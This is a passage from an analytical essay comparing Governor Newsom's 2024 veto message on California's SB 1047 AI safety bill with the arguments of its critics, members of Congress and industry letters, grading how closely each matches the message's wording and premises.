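Jeremy Howard, who runs the AI lab Answer.AI, used language still closer to Newsom's. In April he sent the bill's authors *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety* (2024). In a passage Willison (2024) quoted on his blog, Howard urged lawmakers to regulate applications in "high-risk areas", including medicine, criminal justice and essential infrastructure, rather than the development of models. Newsom later faulted the bill for ignoring whether a system operates in "high-risk environments".

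The resemblance is close, but "high-risk" was already a standard term in AI regulation. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), published on fast.ai three months before Wiener introduced SB 1047, recommended the European Union's approach of regulating "high-risk applications". Newsom's staff could have found the phrase in European law, Howard's submission or many policy papers. Because the words Howard shares with Newsom are not distinctive, his argument gets the grade "same premise".

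In June, in *What policy makers need to know about AI* (2024), Howard restated his view that lawmakers should regulate AI systems, not the models inside them. In a later update, after hearing from the Assembly's privacy committee, he wrote that he now believed the problems he had found came from an error in a definition, and that the bill's original definitions had been meant for systems. If so, the bill's opponents were not the only ones who favored regulating systems.

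### The case for regulating models

Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer who writes about AI policy, answered Narayanan and Kapoor in May with *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024). He argued that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model, and others at the level of the system or the setting where people use it. He thought the task was to find the best level for each risk, and that blanket statements excluding one level do not help. His position is compatible with most of their essay, since they too accepted a few exceptions, such as images of child sexual abuse, which are harmful however they are used.

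Mowshowitz argued in August that SB 1047 would slow AI much less than an approach like that of the EU's AI Act, and would do much more to prevent catastrophes. Nearly every company could ignore SB 1047, whereas rules on how AI is used would also apply to small businesses.

He also defended the size threshold against the charge that it did not measure risk. He considered computation and cost the best available signs that a model might have dangerous capabilities, and the bill used them only to determine which developers had to test for those capabilities. A developer whose tests found nothing dangerous could release the model. Someone had suggested using a capability test such as the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for human, but passing it may have nothing to do with being able to help build a weapon. Developers could also easily escape the law by making a model fail any particular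 test.

His most direct argument against use-based rules was that once a developer has released a highly capable general model, the law can prohibit some uses, but no one can make everyone obey, and the model itself may not obey either. He put this most plainly just after the veto, in his response to Newsom's message, where he wrote that he had explained it "over and over". The problem is worst for open-weight models, because the developer cannot monitor their use or withdraw the copies.

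The two sides were partly thinking of different dangers. Use-based rules work well when the user is a hospital or an employer, which a regulator can inspect and fine, but badly against a criminal who is already willing to break much more serious laws. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that such a criminal needs more than a model. A bioterrorist, for example, also has to obtain materials, grow the pathogen without becoming infected and spread it, and information is not the hardest part. If that remains true, society can protect itself at those other steps. If a future model can guide a novice through most of them, or carry out a cyberattack with little human help, there are fewer steps at which to stop an attack, and the case for controls on the model becomes stronger.

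Ng's comparison of AI models to motors depends on the same fact. A motor adds little to the danger of a guided bomb, and its manufacturer can do nothing to make it safer in that use, but an AI model might contribute much more to an attack, and its developer can at least test for that. The final version of SB 1047 partly reflected this distinction by excluding harms to which the model had not materially contributed. Ng wrote before the August amendments, when his criticism of the liability rules had more force.

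The Carnegie Endowment (2025) later published an argument for regulating large AI developers as companies, much as governments regulate banks and insurers, instead of regulating models or uses. This would keep Mowshowitz's focus on a few powerful developers without relying on the size of each model.

### The reversal over small models

The critics and Newsom differed most sharply over small but capable models. The performance clause in the February bill covered models of any size that performed as well as the largest ones. Ball objected that this brought startups under a law that its supporters described as aimed at large companies.

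Ball pointed to how quickly small models were improving. GPT-3.5, which powered ChatGPT at its 2022 launch, had hundreds of billions of parameters. By early 2024, he wrote, new open models with a small fraction of that number were matching or beating it almost every week. Smaller models were cheaper, used less energy and could run on a person's own device. Ball saw this efficiency as the main aim of open-source AI, and he thought the performance clause would penalize it. In May, Chau repeated the objection in From the New World, warning that startups could not escape the bill by building more efficient models.

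Mowshowitz thought the bill's critics were exaggerating the burden. As he read the early bill, a developer could qualify for an exemption just by pointing out that its model was no more capable than existing models that lacked hazardous capabilities. Most startups catching up with older frontier models could have done this. Ball read the same provision as requiring near certainty from developers, who could go to prison if they were wrong.

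Wiener removed the clause on 5 June and added the $100 million cost floor. The best-supported explanation is that opponents pressured him. Mowshowitz wrote at the time that industry lobbyists and false claims had bullied Wiener into the change, and in August he recalled that "everyone hated" the clause. Pressure was probably not the only reason, though. In an open letter that Chau quoted before the amendment, Wiener wrote that he had intended from the start to let startups "continue innovating unimpeded". The clause conflicted with that aim, so removing it also brought the bill closer to what Wiener had said it would do. There is no evidence that Ball's post in particular persuaded him.

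Suppose that in 2026 a startup uses new methods to match the performance of a 2024 frontier model, using only 10^25 operations, a tenth of the bill's threshold. Under the February text, the startup would have had to comply with the law or qualify for the exemption, which Ball considered a serious flaw. The June text would not have covered the startup. In September, Newsom objected that smaller models might be just as dangerous as the ones the bill covered.

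Ball and Newsom both believed that a small model could rival a large one, but Ball concluded that the law should leave such models alone, while Newsom faulted the law for doing so. On the scale used here, Newsom opposed Ball's argument, although he never mentioned the performance clause. The amendment that answered Ball's objection made Newsom's objection possible, or at least much easier to make.

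The reversal is imperfect because Newsom wrote about "smaller, specialized models", while the February clause measured performance on the general tests used for leading models. A small model good only at designing toxins would probably have done badly on those tests and fallen outside even the original bill. Restoring the clause would have extended the bill to efficient general-purpose models but only partly met Newsom's objection.

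Before the veto, Mowshowitz, the bill's main defender, came closest among the newsletter writers to Newsom's concern. He had complained in June that more and more capable models would escape the law. He still wanted Newsom to sign the bill because he expected the most dangerous models to cost more than $100 million for some time. By August, Ball's list of objections no longer included his complaint about small models.

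### The critics and the message compared

Two of Newsom's other claims have clear but weak matches in the critics' arguments. One is that the bill would harm innovation, as nearly every critic had warned. Ball wrote in February that it would slow AI development substantially, and Ng was especially worried about open-source developers. Newsom could have heard this from almost any opponent of almost any technology law, so the match is weak evidence of influence.

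R Street Institute's *New California AI bill threatens to cripple U.S. innovation*, an opinion article from before the final amendments, comes closest to the veto message on the need for rules to keep pace with technology. It described the "pacing problem", in which technology changes faster than regulators can adapt, and predicted that more small companies would exceed the bill's thresholds as computing became cheaper. That prediction was wrong for newly trained models, because the $100 million floor meant that cheaper computing would exempt more developers. It was more plausible for companies that fine-tuned a covered model, since the fine-tuning threshold had no dollar floor until August. Chau had made a similar prediction in May, before the bill had any dollar floor.

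None of Ball, Narayanan and Kapoor, Ng, Chau or R Street argued that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. Ball came closest in August, when he said he suspected the bill was really about making California's legislators "feel better". He was describing the legislators' motives, whereas Newsom was predicting what the public would believe.

Newsom also avoided the critics' worst mistakes. R Street, for instance, wrote that the Frontier Model Division could use a mandatory "kill switch" at its sole discretion, although the bill required the developer to be able to shut a model down. Brookings listed the shutdown rule and the range of developers covered among the provisions that opponents had misrepresented. Newsom did not object to the shutdown rule, and he correctly described the bill as covering only the largest models.

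No critic's argument received the top grade, "same wording." Every match in the table's second column is graded "same premise," and the third column gives the nearest argument that does not count as adoption.

| Newsom's claim | Critics with the same premise and conclusion | Nearest argument that does not count |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Regulate by actual risk, not cost or computation | Narayanan and Kapoor; R Street | Ng wanted to judge risk by application but did not discuss size |
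| 2. The bill could give a false sense of security | None found | Ball thought the bill would make legislators feel better |
| 3. Smaller models may be as dangerous | None found | Ball and Chau objected to covering small, efficient models (opposed) |
| 4. The bill might curtail innovation | Ball; Ng; Chau; R Street | None needed |
| 5. The bill ignores the setting and use of AI | Narayanan and Kapoor; Ng; Howard; R Street | Ball noted that danger depends on the target's defenses, but he used this to argue against liability |
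| 6. The bill burdens basic functions | Ng | Chau objected to liability for a harmless email that someone combined with malware |
| 7. Rules must keep pace with technology | R Street; Chau | Ball objected that safety standards did not yet exist |
| 8. Rules need an empirical analysis of AI's direction | Ball; Narayanan and Kapoor; Chau | None needed |

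## Letters from Congress and industry that come closer to the wording

The companies, trade groups and members of Congress who wrote to California politicians in August and September 2024 came closer to Newsom's wording than the newsletter critics did. None of the newsletter critics matched his claims that smaller models may be as dangerous as large ones and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security. A business coalition argued three weeks before the veto that the bill overlooked cheap but dangerous models, and Representative Zoe Lofgren used an eight-word phrase that reappears in the veto message. Most of these opponents also wanted the federal government, not California, to deal with the most serious risks from AI, but Newsom rejected that argument.

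### The business coalition and small models

On 6 September, the California Chamber of Commerce (2024), which lobbies for the state's employers, asked Newsom to veto the bill. It wrote on behalf of itself and 13 other organizations, including the trade group TechNet and the National Venture Capital Association. Most of the letter is about liability, customer checks and shutdown rules. Near the end, the Chamber complained that the bill still defined covered models by computing power and cost "rather than capability". It wrote that equating size with risk made the bill "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow", because developers of cheaper, more efficient models that could cause critical harm would go unchecked.

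Like the coalition, Newsom faulted the bill both for covering only the most expensive models when smaller ones might be as dangerous, and for holding large systems to strict standards even in their most basic functions. The coalition shared his premise that cost and computation are poor measures of risk, and his conclusion that the bill therefore protected the public badly. On the scale used here, that counts as "same premise" for claims 1 and 3, and it is the first match for claim 3 from any of the bill's opponents.

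The coalition and Newsom used different wording and referred to different kinds of models. The coalition meant efficient models that do what expensive ones do, while Newsom wrote of "specialized" ones. The February bill's performance clause would have covered many of the efficient models, but Wiener removed it in June after critics attacked it. Other opponents had therefore helped create the gap that the coalition complained about.

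The coalition wrote that no amendment could fix the bill, and it did not ask Wiener to close the gap. It also argued at length that SB 1047 already hurt startups, small businesses and academics. A capability test, which the coalition seemed to prefer, would have brought more of them under the law. The two complaints are hard to combine into a single proposal, and the letter reads more like a list of every available objection. If Newsom's staff took the small-model argument from this letter, they took it from people who were using it to stop the bill rather than widen it.

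The coalition's suggested alternative also resembles what Newsom did. The coalition was willing to support an executive order or a new California bill the following year, perhaps building on safety standards from the U.S. AI Safety Institute. Newsom praised the institute's work in his message and promised to pursue legislation. But governors who veto popular bills usually promise to try again, so this similarity is weaker evidence than the similarity about small models.

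Newsom left out most of the coalition's other arguments. The coalition compared the bill to a law requiring designers of engines above a certain horsepower to guarantee that nobody would ever build a dangerous car with them. This is close to Ng's comparison with electric motors, but it adds the bill's size threshold. Brookings had called talk of "guarantees" a misreading of the bill, because even an earlier and stricter version, which required "reasonable assurance", expressly did not require full certainty. The coalition also wrote that "critical harm" included automated phishing campaigns, but did not mention how much damage a campaign would have to do to qualify.

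### Lofgren's eight words

Lofgren, from San Jose, was the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee. In a letter to Wiener on 7 August, she wrote that she firmly supported AI governance "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety", but that SB 1047 would fall short (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Newsom's veto message used the same eight words to describe the purpose of the guidance on national security risks that the U.S. AI Safety Institute was developing.

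Newsom's staff may have copied the phrase from Lofgren or from someone who had repeated it, or Lofgren and the staff may both have taken it from a third text, such as a federal document or an industry briefing. Two people writing about the same subject could also choose the same words by chance, but that is less likely when the phrase is uncommon. Many people would independently write "guard against" or "risks to public safety," but far fewer would call the risks "demonstrable" and put the whole phrase together in the same way.

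Newsom's staff most likely copied Lofgren's wording, perhaps at second hand. They could have found it without seeing her letter to Wiener, because the California Chamber of Commerce's news site, CalChamber Alert, repeated her words that same week in *CalChamber, Tech Experts, Leading Calif. Democrat Oppose AI Bill*. Lofgren and seven colleagues also wrote to Newsom on 15 August, reworking parts of her earlier letter.

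The similar wording may also come from a common source. Sunny Gandhi, vice president for political affairs at Encode Justice, a youth advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, answered the House members in an open letter, *Setting the Record Straight*. He complained that their arguments clearly echoed the talking points of industry groups that resisted regulation, but he did not trace any particular phrase to those groups.

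Even proof of copying would show only that someone drafting the message had seen Lofgren's words. The drafter could have borrowed a phrase to explain a decision the governor had already made for other reasons.

Newsom also applied the phrase to a different kind of risk. Lofgren contrasted demonstrable risks, such as discrimination and misinformation, with the hypothetical ones she thought the bill addressed, and she saw little scientific evidence that advanced models led to mass casualties. Newsom used her phrase when discussing guidance on national security, which includes threats from biological and nuclear weapons. He therefore treated a kind of danger she considered hypothetical as at least partly demonstrable.

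Both nevertheless made the same broader argument, that the bill lacked a sound basis in evidence and should not become law, and both used this phrase to describe the kind of AI policy they preferred. Lofgren's letter therefore gets the grade "same wording" for claim 8, which no newsletter critic received. It only narrowly qualifies, because the shared words come from Newsom's example of good evidence-based work, and her letter has no similar wording for his actual demand, an "empirical trajectory analysis".

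In her letter, Lofgren cited a paper on open models by newsletter critic Sayash Kapoor and colleagues for her statement about mass casualties. The member of Congress whose words most resemble Newsom's had therefore drawn on Kapoor's research, though from an academic paper rather than *AI Snake Oil*.

### Immature science and hypothetical risks

Lofgren mainly objected that the science of AI safety was too young to support the bill. She wrote that developers had no standard tests for whether a model could cause critical harm, but that the bill based their liability on National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guidance that did not yet exist. She urged the Legislature to put the bill aside for further study.

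Newsom agreed with Lofgren that knowledge was lacking, but about something different. Lofgren thought nobody could reliably measure how dangerous a given model was, while Newsom wanted to know where AI capabilities in general were heading. Better tests would help with both, but a forecast of AI's progress would not tell a developer whether its own model was safe to release.

Wiener answered Lofgren on 11 August, pointing out that NIST had just published a detailed draft on managing the misuse of powerful models and that the largest developers had already made similar safety commitments to the White House and in Seoul. He argued that legislators who waited for completely clear standards would never pass anything. He also argued that the bill could develop over time because it referred to NIST's guidance and industry practice instead of setting rigid requirements of its own. This addressed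 the complaint about adaptability that Newsom made seven weeks later.

Gandhi added, correctly, that the bill did not require anyone to follow NIST's guidance. Developers only had to consider it. Lofgren still had a point about timing, since Wiener conceded that NIST had not issued a final version.

She also complained that the bill was skewed toward hypothetical existential risks and largely ignored misinformation, discrimination, deepfakes, environmental damage and lost jobs. Wiener replied that the bill was about dangers that need not threaten human existence, such as new pathogens and cyberattacks that shut down the power grid or the banks. OpenAI and Anthropic had themselves identified weapons of mass destruction as a potential threat from their models. Wiener also explained that California's Legislature usually uses separate bills for problems like the ones she named, and he listed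 nine on deepfakes, election misinformation, automated decisions and related harms.

On that last point Newsom was closer to Wiener than to Lofgren, since he credited other bills with addressing such problems. His later language is more like Lofgren's. He praised bills on "specific, known risks" and wrote of protecting the public against "actual threats", phrases that imply a contrast with speculative ones. But he did not call the bill's own subject hypothetical.

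The House members' letter of 15 August made these arguments directly to the governor. Lofgren signed it with Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa, all California Democrats. They acknowledged that it was unusual for members of Congress to comment on state legislation, according to Government Technology's *Members of U.S. Congress Urge Veto of California AI Bill*. The passages quoted in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024) closely follow Lofgren's arguments. The members wrote that methods for understanding AI risks were in their infancy, that the bill was skewed toward "extreme misuse scenarios" and hypothetical existential risks, and that they expected "very little public safety benefit" from it. The letter shares Newsom's premise about evidence but adds little to Lofgren's own letter.

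After the August amendments, Lofgren and Eshoo (2024) wrote to state Assembly Speaker Robert Rivas and sent Newsom a copy. They welcomed the bill's new public reporting requirements as a way to learn about the true risks of frontier systems, but found "a lack of evidentiary basis" for such a restrictive law. One can reply to them, as to Newsom, that the bill would have collected some of the evidence they thought was missing.

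They also proposed federal control of the physical tools needed to make weapons of mass destruction as a different way to prevent attacks with such weapons. They argued that California could not stop someone in another state from releasing an open model, which Californians could then download. Newsom did not use this argument, although it would have been one of the stronger objections to a state law on open-weight models.

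### Stock phrases and a missing one

Several other echoes are too common to be strong evidence of borrowing. Newsom and many of the bill's opponents called it "well-intentioned". Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024) reported that Pelosi called it "well-intentioned but ill-informed", and she used both terms again on the radio station KQED. Two technology trade groups, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Consumer Technology Association, also used "well-intentioned" in a joint letter to Newsom on 30 August (SIIA and CTA, 2024). A Democratic governor rejecting a fellow Democrat's bill could easily have praised its intentions without anyone suggesting it.

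The word "infancy" is only slightly more informative. Newsom said AI itself was in its infancy and concluded that rules must be adaptable. Lofgren, the House members and the two trade groups used the word for the science of measuring AI's safety and concluded that the state should wait or leave the work to federal experts.

Newsom and several industry groups also used the term "bad actors". The groups meant people who misuse a model, and they wanted the law to punish those people instead of the developer. Newsom did not explain the term, so it is uncertain whether he meant the same. If he did, his call for "severe consequences" was closer to the industry's position on liability than it first appears.

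| Words in the veto message | Closest words in the letters and statements | Weight of the match |
|---|---|---|
| "to guard against demonstrable risks to public safety" | Identical words in Lofgren's letter of 7 August | Strong: probably copied, directly or indirectly |
| "Smaller, specialized models" may be as dangerous | "Less costly and more efficient" models go unchecked (California Chamber of Commerce) | Moderate: same argument in other words |
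| "a technology still in its infancy" | AI safety science is "still in its infancy" (Lofgren) | Weak: common phrase about a different subject |
| "well-intentioned" | Pelosi; SIIA and CTA; California Chamber of Commerce | Very weak: ordinary politeness |
| "bad actors" | SIIA and CTA; California Chamber of Commerce | Very weak: common phrase, unclear meaning |
| 32 of the 50 leading AI companies | 35 of the 50 (California Chamber of Commerce) | Very weak: common boast, different number |
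| "a false sense of security" | None found | None |

The last row covers the phrase "false sense of security", one of Newsom's best-known objections. The phrase does not appear in Lofgren's letter of 7 August or in the letters from Lofgren and Eshoo, the two chambers of commerce, OpenAI, NetChoice, or SIIA and CTA. No earlier use of it against the bill has been found. Newsom may have introduced it himself, although the expression is common enough that another opponent could have used it first.

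The nearest idea comes from Fei-Fei Li, whom Newsom chose as an adviser on the day of the veto (Fortune, 2024). In an opinion article for *Fortune* on 6 August, Li (2024) wrote that the bill was "far from providing a safeguard". Like the House members, she doubted that it would protect people, but Newsom also claimed that people would believe it did. Li wanted AI legislation to "build consumer confidence", whereas Newsom worried that people would have unjustified confidence in the law.

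Li also called the bill's size threshold arbitrary. She agreed with the conclusion of Newsom's first claim, that the threshold was wrong, but she did not argue that small models were dangerous. She worried that the law might eventually cover academic models, which she wrote were too small to qualify in 2024 but could if governments invested more in university research. Her warning about innovation matches Newsom's, but almost every opponent gave the same warning.

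Much of Li's article focused on the shutdown requirement, which she thought would devastate open-source development because programmers would fear losing the models they built on. Brookings found this harder to classify than the other misreadings because a June amendment limited the duty to copies under the developer's control in one place but seemed to apply it to every covered model in another. Wiener resolved the inconsistency in the final amendments, after Li's article appeared. Brookings was more critical of her claim that "budding coders" would have to predict every use of their models, because the bill applied only to developers with very large budgets. Newsom did not take up either objection.

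### Industry's objection to adaptable rules

Newsom's demand for adaptability conflicts with what some of the bill's industry opponents had asked for. Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI companies, wrote to Wiener on 2 August that the bill would burden startups through an "arbitrary and shifting threshold". The bill's text at the time would have let the planned Frontier Model Division change the compute figures from 2027. The firm thought this gave the regulator "far too much unchecked discretion" and gave startups no guarantee that they would remain outside the law's scope.

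The firm did share Newsom's premise that a fixed threshold would go out of date. It compared the bill to American export controls of the 1990s, which restricted sales of "supercomputers" less powerful than today's smartphones. It reported that the computation used to train AI models was growing 4.1-fold a year, and predicted that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year. But it also objected to giving the state the power to update the threshold.

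Its figures were also misleading. It counted three existing models above 3 × 10^25 operations, but that was the threshold for fine-tuning an already covered model. A newly trained model had to exceed 10^26 operations, more than three times as many, and cost over $100 million. The firm replied that startups routinely exceeded the cost limit, but its evidence was startups that had raised more than $100 million from investors. The limit applied to the cost of computing power for a single model, not to a company's total funding.

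Andreessen Horowitz also argued that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. Brookings attributed this to a misreading of the bill's definition of a developer. When the firm wrote, the bill set no dollar minimum for fine-tuning, but it did set a compute minimum. Reaching that minimum would have cost roughly $21 million at Jack Clark's estimated price, so few startups would have done so by accident.

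The trade association NetChoice (2024) and seven other groups made a similar complaint in a letter to Newsom in late August. They objected that the Government Operations Agency could revise the definition of a covered model with only ambiguous guidance, and that the "average market price" of cloud computing was hard to establish because large customers negotiate their own discounts. The R Street Institute signed the letter and republished it in *Coalition Urges Governor Newsom To Consider Vetoing SB 1047*, although it had warned earlier that technology outpaces regulators. These groups thought the power to update the law created uncertainty for business, whereas Newsom criticized the law as if that power did not exist.

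NetChoice and its partners wrote that the bill's fundamental problem was that it "regulates model development instead of misuse", which resembles Newsom's complaint that it ignored how people use AI. But they wanted laws that punish people who misuse a model, while his examples, such as high-risk environments and sensitive data, also cover legitimate users. Andreessen Horowitz preferred rules for products that reach consumers, mainly because it argued that American technology had prospered under such rules. Both shared Newsom's preference for regulating use but not his full reasoning, so they get the grade "same conclusion only" for claim 5.

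### Letters that borrowed from each other

Newsom had fewer independent sources than the number of letters suggests, because several letters drew on the same members of Congress. NetChoice's group quoted the House members on how difficult it is to control what users do. OpenAI (2024) quoted Lofgren's warning that companies might leave California or withhold their models there. SIIA and CTA also cited the House members, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) cited Lofgren and Khanna. The California Chamber of Commerce ended its letter with Pelosi's phrase "well-intentioned but ill-informed". By September, a reader in the governor's office would have seen the same few arguments many times, so it is very difficult to identify which letter any one of them came from.

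Some of the agreement between the letters and the veto message may reflect views Newsom already held, since lobbyists choose arguments they expect their reader to accept. The California Chamber of Commerce, for example, reminded him of his remark at a Berkeley symposium earlier that year that California could put itself in a "perilous position" if it over-regulated.

In a letter to the governor, SIIA and CTA linked to a Substack post and quoted its description of the bill as "an industry-wide consent order" enacted as if the industry were already guilty. A consent order is a settlement under which a company accused of wrongdoing accepts government supervision. Newsom used neither the phrase nor the argument.

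### Who should regulate

OpenAI made the fullest case for leaving frontier models to the federal government. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener on 21 August and copied the letter to Newsom. He argued that the federal government could best manage the risk of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons because it had the intelligence agencies, the technical experts and the means to negotiate with other countries. He said that if states competed for the few people who understood these risks, they would weaken the federal effort. He accepted that states could legislate on narrower matters such as biased hiring software and deepfakes.

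The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote to Newsom the next day that the bill was premature and would duplicate federal work. SIIA and CTA wanted federal coordination to remain "the backbone" of AI policy. Lofgren and Eshoo agreed, even though they had defended California's privacy and clean-air rules when others in Congress wanted federal law to override them. They thought AI was different because the federal government had a substantial interest in it and alone could negotiate international agreements.

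Newsom rejected this position outright. He said the state might have to act alone if Congress did not, as the bill's supporters had argued. Wiener had told Lofgren that Congress had passed almost no major technology law in decades, apart from the ban on TikTok, and that California had repeatedly stepped in where Congress had not. Gandhi made the same point to the House members and reminded them that Congress could override a state law at any time.

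Newsom also cited the U.S. AI Safety Institute as an example of the evidence on which California's own rules should rest, whereas OpenAI, SIIA and CTA had cited it as a reason to let the federal government take the lead.

Some opponents were less committed to federal control than these letters suggest. Mark Surman, president of Mozilla, opposed the bill because of its effect on open-source developers, but he told Roll Call that California could be a leader in AI regulation. The California Chamber of Commerce argued that global issues required federal solutions, yet it was open to a state measure in 2025.

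Newsom also disagreed with the letters about the danger itself. The California Chamber's coalition wrote that the threats "in no way appear to be imminent". NetChoice and its partners called the harms "entirely theoretical" and cited research concluding that language models cannot acquire new skills independently and so pose no existential threat. Newsom wrote that AI's capabilities were growing "at an impressive pace" and that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

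Newsom also did not use their most common economic argument. Lofgren, OpenAI, the California Chamber, SIIA and CTA, and Andreessen Horowitz all warned that the bill would drive companies, talent or investment out of the state. Wiener replied that the bill applied to any covered developer doing business in California, so a company could not avoid it by moving its headquarters to Texas. Newsom mentioned the state's leading AI companies with pride but did not predict that any of them would leave.

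Lofgren addressed both the agreement and the dispute in House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto of Over-Restrictive California AI* (2024), a press release from the day of the veto. She recalled telling California's leaders that rules on AI risk should rest on "empirical data", and she repeated that the federal government should handle the issue. Newsom had used the word "empirical" in his veto message, while Lofgren's letters of 7 and 19 August had used the phrase "evidentiary basis".

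## What Newsom and others said about his reasons

Newsom spoke publicly about AI regulation at a state summit in May 2024 and at a technology conference in September. He worried about losing California's lead in AI, harming open-source developers and legislating against hypothetical dangers. In the remarks reporters quoted, he did not complain that the bill left out small models or might give the public a false sense of security. He apparently first raised those two objections in the veto message, which helps explain why many readers doubted them.

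### Newsom's remarks before the veto

The summit took place on 29 May, eight days after the Senate first passed SB 1047. According to Stanford HAI, the Stanford AI institute that co-hosted it, the venue was the Commonwealth Club in San Francisco. The California Chamber of Commerce later called it a Berkeley symposium, and the University of California, Berkeley, helped organize it.

There Newsom warned against over-regulation, in words the Chamber later quoted to him, and said he did not want to lose the AI industry to other states or countries. White (2024), in *Gavin Newsom warns against perils of over-regulating AI*, took this as a signal to the Democratic legislators who were advancing dozens of AI bills. GovTech's *AI Summit* reported that Newsom also said the legislators behind some 20 AI bills then in the Legislature understood the subject to varying degrees.

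Newsom then moderated a conversation between Fei-Fei Li and Jennifer Chayes, two of the three experts he named as advisers four months later. According to Courthouse News' *California governor holds 'fireside chat' about AI*, Li criticized a bill, almost certainly SB 1047, that would regulate AI by model size. She worried it might hurt smaller developers while protecting big technology companies. She called an extinction-level crisis more science fiction than reality, and described disinformation, bias and privacy as "much more real problems". Chayes argued that AI should be open source.

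This is the best-documented instance of Newsom hearing a critic's argument in person. He later rejected the size threshold because, he wrote, small models might be dangerous. Li had also rejected it, but out of concern for small developers, so her argument counts as "same conclusion only" on the scale used here.

On 17 September, with the bill on his desk, Newsom discussed it on stage with Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff at the company's Dreamforce conference. According to TechCrunch's *Governor Newsom on California AI bill SB 1047* (2024), he was concerned about the bill's "outsized impact" and "the chilling effect, particularly in the open source community". He said he had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones, and later said, "I can't solve for everything." Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024) adds that he called some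 of the other AI bills awaiting his signature "more surgical".

He also suggested that people had probably overstated how much SB 1047 would disrupt the industry overnight. He worried more that several wrong bills could hurt California's position over a few years. TechCrunch noted that he may have been telling his audience, who worked in technology, what they wanted to hear.

Newsom may have taken the phrase "chilling effect" from the bill's opponents. *Open Letter*, a petition asking him for a veto, warned that the bill would stifle open-source AI and have "a downstream chilling effect" on investment and small businesses. Its list of signatories was last updated on 16 September, the day before Newsom spoke. But the phrase is common in arguments about regulation, so the match is weak evidence that he had seen the petition.

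The word "demonstrable" is more informative. At Dreamforce, twelve days before Lofgren's phrase appeared in his veto message, Newsom contrasted demonstrable risks with hypothetical ones, as she had in August. He was therefore already using the idea himself before the veto, so it was not just a phrase that an aide added to the final draft.

| What Newsom said before the veto | What reached the veto message |
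|---|---|
| California could lose its lead in AI | Praise for the state's AI companies and a brief warning about innovation |
| The bill could have a chilling effect, particularly on open source | Nothing about open source |
| He had to weigh demonstrable risks against hypothetical ones | "Demonstrable risks", with no mention of hypothetical ones |
| Some other AI bills were "more surgical" | Praise for bills on "specific, known risks" |
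| He felt responsible for addressing the "more extreme concerns" about AI | Agreement that California must act before a catastrophe |

The most surprising omission from the veto message is the argument about open source. Newsom had singled out harm to open source at Dreamforce, and it was one of the newsletter critics' main objections, but he gave no reason for dropping it.

### The other bills and the advisers

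Newsom's office counted 17 AI bills that he had signed in the 30 days before the veto, although its list has 18 entries. He signed five of them on the day of his Dreamforce appearance, some on stage. Most of the bills dealt with harms that had already occurred, such as deceptive election videos, sexual deepfakes and unauthorized digital copies of performers.

Some of these laws also fit the criteria that Newsom faulted SB 1047 for ignoring. SB 1120 regulates how health insurers use AI to decide whether to cover treatment, and requires them to consider each patient's medical history and circumstances. AB 3030 requires certain health care providers to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their care. Both laws concern sensitive data, and SB 1120 also covers critical decisions. Newsom's stated preference for regulating uses of AI therefore matched the bills he signed that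 month, which makes it more credible than his complaint about small models.

On the day of the veto, Newsom's office announced three advisers: Li, Chayes and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar. Li had publicly opposed the bill. *California's AI Act Vetoed*, a column in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM*, lists Chayes as an opponent too, but does not list Cuéllar.

Supporters of the bill objected to the choice. Teri Olle, the director of Economic Security California Action, which co-sponsored SB 1047, called it "ironic" to give the task to people who had spoken out against the bill. Li answered that it would be ironic to design safeguards without experts from universities and startups. Li had her own AI startup, and Andreessen Horowitz was one of its lead investors, according to *Things I learned making the SB 1047 documentary*, a filmmaker's account of the campaign.

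Newsom's administration had been working with Li's and Chayes's universities since his executive order on AI in September 2023, so their appointments are weak evidence that he was rewarding the bill's critics. But they show that two opponents of the bill had a working relationship with his administration well before he made his decision.

### Who tried to persuade him

White and Korte's Politico article *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024) gives the fullest account of the lobbying. The bill's opponents included Meta, OpenAI and the investors Marc Andreessen, Garry Tan and Ron Conway, who had supported both Newsom and Wiener. Opponents hired prominent lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to Newsom. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* names one such lobbyist, Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant whom Andreessen Horowitz had hired.

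Nancy Pelosi, who opposed the bill and is close to Newsom, praised him online less than an hour after the veto. Conway, Tan and Reid Hoffman, a major Democratic donor, also welcomed the decision.

Lobbying spending and campaign donations are harder to connect to the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* reports that Facebook and Google together spent nearly $800,000 on lobbying California officials in the first half of 2024. But that sum covered dozens of measures besides SB 1047, and the companies spent it before the bill reached Newsom. More than half a dozen technology executives and investors, including Conway, had each given over $100,000 to Newsom's campaign against an attempt to remove him from office.

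Supporters also lobbied Newsom. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* reported that more than 125 people in the entertainment industry signed a letter asking him to approve the bill. Elon Musk endorsed it. Backstage at Dreamforce, Newsom listened to two leading AI figures argue for and against the bill. He later told the Los Angeles Times that the decision on this kind of bill "depends on who the last person on the call was".

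If he meant that literally, a late conversation could have mattered more than months of published criticism. But White and Korte called the veto one of his least surprising moves of the year, because he had long warned against over-regulation and had opposed other restrictions on technology companies. He may have wanted to sound open to persuasion while both sides were still lobbying him.

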